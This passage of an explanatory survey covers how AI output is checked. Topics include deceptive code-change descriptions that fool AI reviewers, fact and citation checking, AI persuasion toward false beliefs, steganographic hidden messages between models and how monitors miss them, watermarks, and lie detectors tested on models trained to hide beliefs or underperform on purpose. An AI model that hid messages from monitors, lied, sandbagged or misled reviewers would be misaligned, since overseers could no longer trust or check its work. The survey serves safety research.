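Attackers can also lie about what a change does. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) reversed real security repairs to restore the old flaws, then presented the changes with 15 kinds of deceptive description. Eight AI reviewers decided whether to approve each change. Because the same code appeared with different descriptions, the researchers could measure a reviewer's ability to detect a flaw separately from its susceptibility to deception.

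Claims that the reviewer couldn't check were the most effective, while reviewers more often caught false claims that the change itself contradicted. One kind of description fooled the model GLM-5 most often. Of the changes it wrongly approved with that description, it rejected more than 80% when the same code came with a different description. It could evidently find fault with most of these changes, but accepted the description's reason for overlooking the problem.

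Stronger models did far better. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every kind of description, while weaker models rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective kinds. Opus 4.7 explicitly pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, yet it was one of the two most robust reviewers, so a reviewer can resist a false description without pointing out the deception.

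The gap between strong and weak models is partly due to how Melo and colleagues chose the changes. They started with 2,250 and kept the 1,062 that had fooled at least one of two small models. Those two models were also among the eight reviewers, so the selection lowered their scores. The benchmark contains only flawed changes, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Even the strongest reviewers didn't always explain the danger. When the flaw made a program use memory after releasing it, Opus 4.7 gave a security reason in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%, although reviewers often described the programming error itself.

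Melo and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the claims in a change's description and test each one against the code or independent evidence. This would remove much of the attacker's advantage, because a claim that nobody can check would no longer count in the change's favor. Honest authors would have to supply more evidence, since some of their true claims are also hard to check.

Neither benchmark measures how well reviewers would do against code that a skilled attacker designed to fool them. Most of the flaws in both were accidents that developers later repaired. Reversing a repair to restore the flaw also centers the change on the faulty code, which may make the flaw easier to spot than it was originally, as Yang and colleagues point out in their study of accidental vulnerabilities. The attackers in SEVRA-Bench got only one attempt at each change and couldn't adjust their story after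 a rejection. In the Backdoor Code game, producers designed their own flaws, but the producers were older models working on short programs. Stronger reviewers are clearly better at resisting a fixed set of deceptive changes, but nobody has published a comparable test in which the attackers improve too.

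## Checking factual claims

False descriptions fooled AI code reviewers most often when the reviewers couldn't check them. A code reviewer can at least compare a description with the code, but someone checking a statement about the world has much less to inspect. The specification is simple, since a sentence like "The bridge opened in 1932" only has to be true. But the checker can't tell from the words whether it is, and has to remember when the bridge opened or look it up.

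### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Recognizing a name is usually easier than recalling it. Davidson and colleagues call the same difference in language models a *factual* generation-verification gap, and distinguish it from two others. A *computational* gap exists when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with 3-SAT. An *aesthetic* gap exists when a judge can recognize excellent writing but couldn't write anything as good. The factual gap is the easiest to study, because facts have right answers and researchers can trace a model's knowledge to particular training sentences.

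Outsiders can't tell how often a real fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote each one in ten different sentences. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could state the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

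In every family and at both sizes, the models recognized the facts before they could state them. At one stage, a model could judge proposed answers much better than chance but could state almost none of the correct ones itself. Further training usually closed this gap, though the small Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The gap probably arises because judging an answer only requires a yes or no, while stating a name requires getting every part of it right.

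Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the original ones. Their ability to judge answers declined more gradually and then stabilized, at a higher level in the larger models.

When Davidson and colleagues changed facts by rewriting the training sentences to give new answers, the models learned to state the new answers. But as checkers they accepted both the new answers and the old ones, because none of the training sentences indicated that the old ones were now wrong. New information seldom comes with a list of what it replaces, so a checker that relies on memory may approve outdated claims. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this problem with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random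 song from the top ten.

### How the checker's lead changes with knowledge

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real facts from 2002 to 2024. People write a lot about closing prices in the S&P 500 stock index, less about the scores of NBA basketball games, and very little about old winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The results fell into three stages:

1. With too little coverage, a model can neither state a fact nor check it.
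2. With more coverage, it can check the fact better than it can state it.
3. With plenty of coverage, it does both well and the gap closes.

Recent facts tended to be at a later stage than old ones. Stock prices reached the third stage earliest, while lottery numbers didn't fully reach it for any year.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 can state the correct score for only about half of the games from that period. But when shown a proposed score, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 88% of the incorrect ones. If the two judgments are independent, asking it about both scores gives these results:

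| | Accepts Bob's score | Rejects Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score | 10% | 70% |
| Rejects Alice's score | 2% | 18% |

The checker's lead shrinks as a model learns a subject well, because neither producing nor checking accuracy can exceed 100%. Consistent with this, smaller versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had wider gaps than larger ones. But when a model first starts to learn a fact, a gap opens. As models improve, the lead may therefore move to more obscure facts rather than disappear.

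More reasoning didn't noticeably improve the models' ability to state facts or their overall ability to check them. This makes sense, because reasoning can't produce a fact such as a lottery number. A second model may also help less than one would hope. The GPT and Gemini models were each right more than 90% of the time on stock prices, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict.

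These tests used simple facts and mostly compared a model with itself. The difficulty of checking also depends on which false answer is offered. "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a deceptive producer would choose a plausible one.

### Checking against sources

A checker that can consult sources does not depend on its memory. Checking a claim is the same task whether a person or a machine wrote it, and whether or not the writer believed it.

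Checking a factual claim is easiest when the checker is given a document and asked whether it supports the claim. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best systems on a public leaderboard average about 79.5% balanced accuracy across 11 sets of such claims. Their company makes one of these systems, which combines several models. Two of those models, used alone, caught only about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones.

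Newer producers don't reliably make fewer of these errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a document. The latest models from four leading companies had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while the rate for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was 5.6%.

Usually the checker also has to find the document. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with each of the six ratings weighted equally. Standard models without outside sources scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help the Gemini models, which rarely cited any page. When given summaries of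 PolitiFact articles, the best models reached about 0.90.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limit is access to the right information, not the ability to reason about it. However, their summaries included PolitiFact's rating, so a model could copy the answer. The result shows that checking becomes easy once someone else has done the work, but it is weaker evidence about new claims, for which no fact-checking article exists. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

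AI checkers can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined verdicts by Grok, a chatbot that people on the social network X often ask to check posts. A second AI system, Perplexity, confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones among the posts Perplexity could resolve. In an earlier study, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on only 57.9% of posts. The two studies used different posts and categories, so the checkers may not account for all of the difference.

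### Long research reports

AI agents now write research reports that can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single claim can take an expert hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields. Some were hidden test claims with known answers, and about four fifths of these contained planted errors. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored about 80%, so the experts must have missed many of the planted errors.

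The experts did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's verdict and evidence. After three rounds with increasingly strong AI checkers, they judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. Experts switched to the right answer about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept the right answer slightly more often when they had been right and the AI was wrong. When both had been wrong, no expert found the right answer.

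The best AI checker in the experiment searches for whole documents and then asks detailed questions about them. The table compares it with SAFE, an earlier system that judges claims from short search results.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (2024), with GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | Negligible |
| New checker, ten related claims at a time, with GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| New checker, one claim at a time, with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
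| New checker, one claim at a time, with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |

At these prices, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten. Simpler methods cost much less. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a cost of about 3 cents per claim for GPT-4o with web search, and about 1 cent for its own system, which is built on small models.

The last two rows show that a stronger model checks the same claims better, but not what would happen if the models that write the reports also improved.

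### Checking the citations

A producer can save the checker some searching by citing its sources, much as it can supply a proof. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports with links, and an AI judge compared each claim with the page it cited. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, so a reader who just clicked on a few links would think the reports were much better supported than they were.

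More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suspect the models mix up facts when they combine so many sources.

The exact figures depend on the AI judge, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which may be stricter than the way some of the models use citations. An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false.

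*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example of each possibility. One AI-written financial report stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gave the date as 3 November. Another report correctly gave the price of a corporate takeover as $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. Checking the citations catches the first error, but a strict checker would also reject the correct takeover price.

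Even a perfect citation check can't test claims that lack citations, and a source that supports a claim can still be outdated, disputed or unrepresentative of the wider research.

### Why refuting a claim takes longer than writing it

A writer can make up a claim without consulting anything, while a checker has to work out what evidence would settle it, find that evidence and decide whether to trust it. Suppose a writer invents the sentence "Inspectors found cracks in the dam in 2019." If inspectors visited that year and their report is public, one page may refute the claim. If there was no inspection, there is no report to find, so the checker has to search the records of every agency that might have sent inspectors, and may still wonder whether a record is missing. This illustrates Cook's point that it is hard to show that something doesn't exist.

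Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *VEX-Bench* how much it costs to write and to check false or misleading news-style articles. A model could write one for 1.45 cents on average, while checking it with an AI agent that had web search cost 17.86 cents, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writing model to 169 for the cheapest, mostly because writing costs varied. Checking always cost between about 15 and 22 cents.

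These ratios will change with prices. Search fees made up about two thirds of the cost of checking, so cheaper searches would help the checker. The estimate also left out the cost of failed attempts to produce an article. But the 18 cents covered only an attempt to check the article, and the agent couldn't settle some claims.

Checkers can partly make up for the extra effort by sharing their work. Once somebody has published a careful refutation, later checkers can find it with one search, as the GPT models did when they found PolitiFact's articles. Checking a false claim that thousands of people repeat therefore takes much less work than checking thousands of different false claims. *Asking Grok* (2026) nevertheless found that demand for fact-checks on X outpaces supply.

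### Claims with no accessible source

Some evidence is unavailable to the checker however much work it does. A claim may be about a private conversation, unpublished data or an event from an hour ago. In *VEX-Bench*, some false claims named real institutions, but checking them would have required an expert or data that wasn't public.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, checked the accuracy of claims a model writes from memory. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, starting from one subject and following the links in its own text. They then checked a random sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and were not enough to settle 30.5%.

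The share of unsettled claims rose from 4% for subjects one link from the start to 43% for subjects six links away, while the share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. Some of the unsettled claims are probably true but obscure, and others are plausible inventions. If the settled verdicts are right, between about 1% and 32% of the claims in the random sample are false.

A checker that accepted only supported claims would reject nearly a third of the model's output, including many claims that may be true. Stronger models could make this problem worse if their output includes more facts that few accessible sources cover.

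### Persuasive false claims from stronger models

There is good evidence that AI can persuade people of false claims, but less evidence about how this changes as models improve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. On average, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model raised its persuasive effect by 1.6 percentage points. How a model was trained and instructed often made more difference than its size.

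Models were most persuasive when told to give people a lot of information, but this also made them less accurate. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

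An AI checker with web search rated the claims in the experiment after the conversations had ended, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But a person in the middle of a nine-minute conversation has no time to look up 25 claims.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when told to argue against it. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to argue for them. When another conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped back, and in the earlier experiments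 it fell below where it had started.

Neither experiment tested whether a checker with access to sources finds a stronger model's false claims harder to refute. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong answers were harder to spot, but their checkers had to judge the reasoning without looking anything up. If a clear public record contradicts a claim, better writing shouldn't make the record harder to find.

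Better writing could matter more when every individual claim is true. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, and by about 5 points when told to use only accurate information. The model might mention that a company's records burned in a fire and that its director had sold shares a week earlier, and leave the listener to connect the two, so a fact-checker who looked up each statement would find nothing to correct.

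## Hidden messages and machine-written text

A text in which every statement is true and fairly presented can still hide a secret message for another reader, or the fact that a machine wrote it for someone who claims to be the author. A checker can't catch either by looking for mistakes. The checker has to judge whether the text carries a message, or whether a person or a machine wrote it, using only statistical evidence from the text.

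*Steganography* hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides only its content. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can see that somebody sent unreadable data, but a steganographic message looks like an ordinary letter. In the standard example, two prisoners (the producers) plan an escape in letters that a warden (the checker) reads.

### What the best possible detector can catch

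Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two distributions. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* among ordinary letters, and *Q*(*x*) its probability among letters that carry a message. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two, which in bits is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

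where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. For scale, the relative entropy between a fair coin and one that lands heads 68% of the time is about 0.1 bits.

This number limits every detector, however clever. If a detector has a false-alarm rate *f* and misses a share *m* of the message-carrying texts, then

*f* log₂(*f* / (1 − *m*)) + (1 − *f*) log₂((1 − *f*) / *m*) ≤ *D*.

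With no false alarms, this simplifies to *m* ≥ 2⁻ᴰ. If *D* is 0.1 bits, the warden misses at least 93% of the messages. Accepting a 5% false-alarm rate lowers that minimum only to about 83%.

The warden can detect hidden messages more reliably as the prisoners write more letters, because the relative entropies of independent letters add up. A hundred letters at 0.1 bits each give 10 bits, which lowers the minimum chance of missing a prisoner who hides a message in every letter to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The table shows this minimum for a warden who judges all the letters together and never raises a false alarm.

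| Relative entropy per letter | 1 letter | 10 letters | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01 bits | 99% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A real warden may do much worse than the first two rows show, because they assume the best possible test, which requires knowing both distributions. In the last row, where the value is exactly zero, a letter with a hidden message is just as likely as an ordinary one to contain any given words, so more data never helps the warden.

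### The square-root law

Traditional steganography makes small changes to an existing object, such as a photograph, called the cover. If the sender doesn't know the exact statistics of ordinary photographs, the changes will slightly distort those statistics. In many such systems, the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the cover's size. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a cover four times as large can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk of detection.

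This follows from the same statistical testing that lies behind Cachin's bound. When a sender changes a small fraction *r* of a cover's *n* elements, the relative entropy per element is typically proportional to *r*², so the total is proportional to *nr*². If the sender changes *k* elements, then *r* = *k*/*n* and the total is proportional to *k*²/*n*. To keep the risk of detection constant, *k* can grow only as fast as √*n*.

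This favors the checker in the long run. If a million elements can safely hide 1,000 bits, 100 million can safely hide only 10,000, so a sender who keeps hiding messages at a constant rate will eventually become detectable.

Security figures given per element can hide how much evidence a whole sequence provides. According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Cachin also used a looser standard for long sequences, which only requires the relative entropy per element to approach zero. The total can still grow. If it is 0.1 × √*n* bits for *n* elements, a sequence of 10,000 elements has only 0.001 bits per element but 10 bits altogether, which could be enough for a warden who examines the whole sequence to detect a hidden message.

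*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for imperfect systems in which each element of the cover depends statistically only on the one before, and the sender's changes are independent. The law does not apply to a sender who knows the ordinary distribution exactly, because that sender can produce message-carrying texts with the same distribution, which makes the relative entropy zero. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that this is possible for sources with a limited memory of what came before. The hidden message can then grow in proportion to the length of the text.

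Researchers have disagreed about which of these results matters in practice. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt" and attributes the disagreement to different views of what a realistic system is. The 2009 paper argues that perfect systems are unlikely for complex covers such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows the source perfectly.

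### Text from a known model

Anyone who runs a language model can work out exactly how likely it is to produce any given text, because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The sender can also write a new cover instead of altering an existing one, and *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can do this can break the square-root law.

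How much a message can hide depends on how much freedom the model has in choosing its words, so an answer to "What is the capital of France?" could hide very little. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says the capacity is proportional to the number of tokens times the entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. The survey estimates several bits per token for typical messages between AI agents. At two bits per token, a 500-token message could in theory hide 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text.

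When text with a hidden message has the same distribution as the model's ordinary text, a warden gains nothing from having the same model. A more capable warden would do no better, as long as the text is the only evidence. By contrast, the kernel that checks formal proofs doesn't have to improve when producers do.

Two conditions limit this result. The hidden message blends in only with that model's ordinary output, so a warden who expects letters from a person might be suspicious of the prose itself. The theorem also applies to a sender who can calculate the exact probabilities and control how the text is chosen. It doesn't cover a chatbot that tries to hide a message while answering a question, so experiments are needed to measure how well a chatbot can do this.

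### Tests of current models

Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, asked 28 models from six families to answer an everyday question while hiding a sequence of numbers in the answer. Many scored close to zero at every length. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer on short sequences, got these results:

| Digits to hide | Numbers hidden correctly | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
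| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

Even eight digits hold at most 27 bits, far less than a few hundred words could hide in theory. The models also failed to hide complex thinking. In 83 trials, none of five other models secretly solved a math problem while writing about something else.

But the ability was growing. Averaged over all lengths, the share of numbers hidden correctly rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did worse than the older GPT-4.1, probably because they refused more often. A refusal didn't always mean the text was clean, since GPT-5.2 refused and then partly complied in 6 of 644 trials. The newest of these models date from late 2025, and Karpov turned off their private reasoning where possible, so current models may well do better.

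Most studies count a hidden message as a success when a second model, the receiver, recovers it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 texts from three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and used a program to check separately whether each text contained the message. In 168 cases the message was there but the receiver missed it, so the usual score understates how often models manage to hide a message.

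The receivers also differed in how many messages they recovered from the same 158 texts. Gemini recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, which may have helped. On a set of 72 texts, extra guidance raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30, so a model that fails to read a hidden message may only need better instructions.

Gemini's recoveries can also make its reading seem more accurate than it is. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the changed version in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini may be correcting small errors to make the message more plausible.

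The most worrying result for checkers is that 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini, contained the message in a form the instructions hadn't specified. In one set of 400 texts, Gemini recovered 331 messages although the original checking program had found none in the expected form. That program knew the message and the instructions. A monitor would know neither, but it would only have to notice that something was hidden.

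### Whether monitors notice

A common way to monitor for hidden messages is to ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this can miss hidden messages that look normal and flag strange wording that is a harmless side effect of training. Comparing the text with a sample of innocent texts doesn't solve the problem, because collecting the sample requires knowing which texts are innocent.

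Checkers can also examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. The 2026 survey describes a test in which simple classifiers perfectly separated colluding agents from honest ones when the collusion resembled the classifiers' training examples, but did substantially worse on unfamiliar forms. Malware classifiers have the same weakness, and a producer can exploit it by choosing a new scheme.

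Anwar and colleagues propose detecting hidden messages by their effect on the receiver, since a hidden message is useful only if it changes how the receiver acts. The auditor compares the receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the secret code. Suppose a text raises the receiver's success rate on a programming task from 40% to 70%, but the sentinel's only from 40% to 45%. The receiver gained 25 points more than the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues call this difference the steganographic gap, and it suggests that the receiver found something in the text that the sentinel couldn't.

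This can work even when the text is statistically perfect, so it avoids Cachin's bound by giving the checker different evidence. In controlled experiments, the measured gap changed with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. But the method requires a task that the hidden message affects and a sentinel about as capable as the receiver. If the receiver is much stronger, it may get more out of an innocent text because it understands the text better, and the auditor would see a gap even though there is no hidden message.

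A checker can also reword a text before anyone uses it, which destroys messages that depend on the exact words. In early 2026, Anthropic used paraphrasing to test Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved math problems just as well when paraphrases replaced its written reasoning, which suggests it wasn't hiding useful content there. However, Anwar and colleagues point out that some hidden messages can survive paraphrasing.

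Later models may be harder to monitor. Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor, including readable reasoning, are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026).

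### Telling human and machine writing apart

Detecting machine-written text is a similar problem, except that the producer may not be trying to hide anything. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. If 30% of machine texts and 20% of human texts have some feature, and no other feature or combination of features separates them better, the distance is 0.1.

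Every detector flags a set of texts, so its recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. If that distance is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts, and no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 55%.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) turns this into a limit on the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If *V* is the total variation distance, the area is at most

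½ + *V* − *V*²/2.

At a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.595. In the paper's experiments, the estimated distance shrank as language models became more advanced. If that trend continued, better producers would make even the best possible detector worse. But it doesn't have to continue, because developers train chatbots to give helpful answers, which doesn't require them to write like typical people.

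*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that the limit looks severe only because it considers one short sample. As the checker collects more sentences from the same source, the distance between the two kinds of collection approaches 1 exponentially fast. Suppose 55% of a machine's sentences and 45% of a person's have a certain feature, and the sentences are independent. The best balanced accuracy that a checker can get from this feature is then:

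| Sentences from one source | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 100 | About 84% |
| 500 | About 99% |

Sentences in a document are not independent, but according to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a version of the result covers dependent samples. The checker still needs enough text from a single source. If a student writes half of an essay and a chatbot writes the rest, the checker gets a mixture. Longer samples don't help if the two distributions are identical, as they are in perfect steganography.

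These formulas describe the best possible detector, and an actual one can be far worse. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of machine-written texts in a difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. The 17-point difference between those rates implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.17 on that test, but the true distance could have been much larger. A poor detector may be using the wrong features, so its failure doesn't show that a better one is impossible.

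### Watermarks

Developers can make detection easier by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can recognize. This helps the checker because the developers deliberately make the distributions of machine-written and human-written text different. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* acknowledges that the limit on the area under the curve can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

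Suppose a secret property normally holds for half of all words, and a watermark raises that to 60%. In 400 words, ordinary text would have about 200 words with the property, usually within 10 or so of that, while watermarked text would have about 240. A checker could tell most watermarked texts of that length from ordinary ones with few false alarms. In 25 words, the expected counts are 12.5 and 15, which are too close to tell apart reliably.

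A watermark is a kind of hidden message, and the checker is its intended reader. In principle, the theory that helps the prisoners hide messages also lets a developer add a watermark that readers without the key can't detect. The watermark can therefore work without making a better language model's style more recognizable.

Rewriting can undo much of this advantage. If someone rewords a watermarked text until it closely resembles human writing, the limit from total variation distance applies again. The detector must then either flag more human texts by mistake or miss more machine-written ones, according to the 2023 survey of detection.

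Watermarking also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can usually leave the watermark out. A missing watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote a text, though a detected one can be strong evidence that a particular model did.

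## Detecting lies told by language models

To catch a lie, a checker has to compare what a model stated with what it believes, and nobody can look up a model's beliefs. Showing that a statement is false isn't enough, because it may be an innocent error, like many that fact-checkers deal with. A watermark can identify the model that wrote a text, but it can't show whether the model was honest.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, meaning that the model itself represents it as false. This definition is broader than the everyday one because it doesn't require an intent to deceive, but it excludes misleading answers that contain only true statements.

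### Why belief is hard to establish

Suppose developers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it would output the same words if it had come to believe the claim or had learned to produce the sentence as a reflex.

Researchers can sometimes infer what a model believes by asking it in a neutral setting. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. It then added a hint that pointed to another answer, and if the model switched, it counted the new answer as a lie.

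Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can detect, which may make the tests too easy.

Many earlier tests have the opposite problem, because the models in them may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable at describing its own behavior. The ordinary Llama model falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases when asked about four hidden behaviors it hadn't been trained to have. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of cases.

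### Four lie detectors

A checker can read what the model wrote, ask it further questions, or examine its internal activity. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors that use these kinds of evidence:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation, including any reasoning the model wrote before it answered. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
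- The unrelated-questions detector asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects. A small classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favors "yes" or "no" after a lie.
- The Apollo probe reads the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. This one learned from examples in which a prompt called for honesty or deception.
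- The Did-You-Lie probe combines a follow-up question with a reading of internal activity. It asks the model whether it lied and examines the activity behind the "yes" or "no", so it can work even if that answer is another lie.

The researchers set the thresholds of the last three detectors to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Results can depend heavily on the threshold. The original study of the Apollo probe reported 96% recall on one test, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code didn't set the threshold the way the study described. When they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%.

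### Lies told on instruction

For the first test, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

The tested models range from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of them, ordered from least to most capable on a general index.

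| Model tested | Judge | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 84% | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97% | 95% | 93% | 76% |
| GLM 5.1 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 84% | 73% | 78% |

Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable ones. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the two always rose together. There were large exceptions, such as Kimi K2.6.

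This is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, where stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot. The judge stayed the same throughout, so its scores rose because stronger producers were easier to catch. In the Mafia game, by contrast, the villagers did better against the killer because they became more capable.

Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from newer models writing out their reasoning. The judge's four lowest scores, all 60% or less, were on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't reason in writing before they answer. The judge could presumably tell that these models' trivia answers were wrong, but not whether they were lies or mistakes.

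### Models trained to keep a secret

For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. In one design, the model acts on the belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately does badly on math questions in English, and in a third, it makes up citations about AI safety. The researchers first described the secret in a prompt and collected the model's answers, then trained the model on edited versions of those answers without the prompt.

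To check that the beliefs were real, they kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. They also tried unfamiliar tasks. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, one model used the feminine form. Across such tasks, models built on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on their belief about gender 78% of the time.

The detectors then had to separate false denials of the secret from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's hair color. The table gives median scores, including the area under the curve (the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer).

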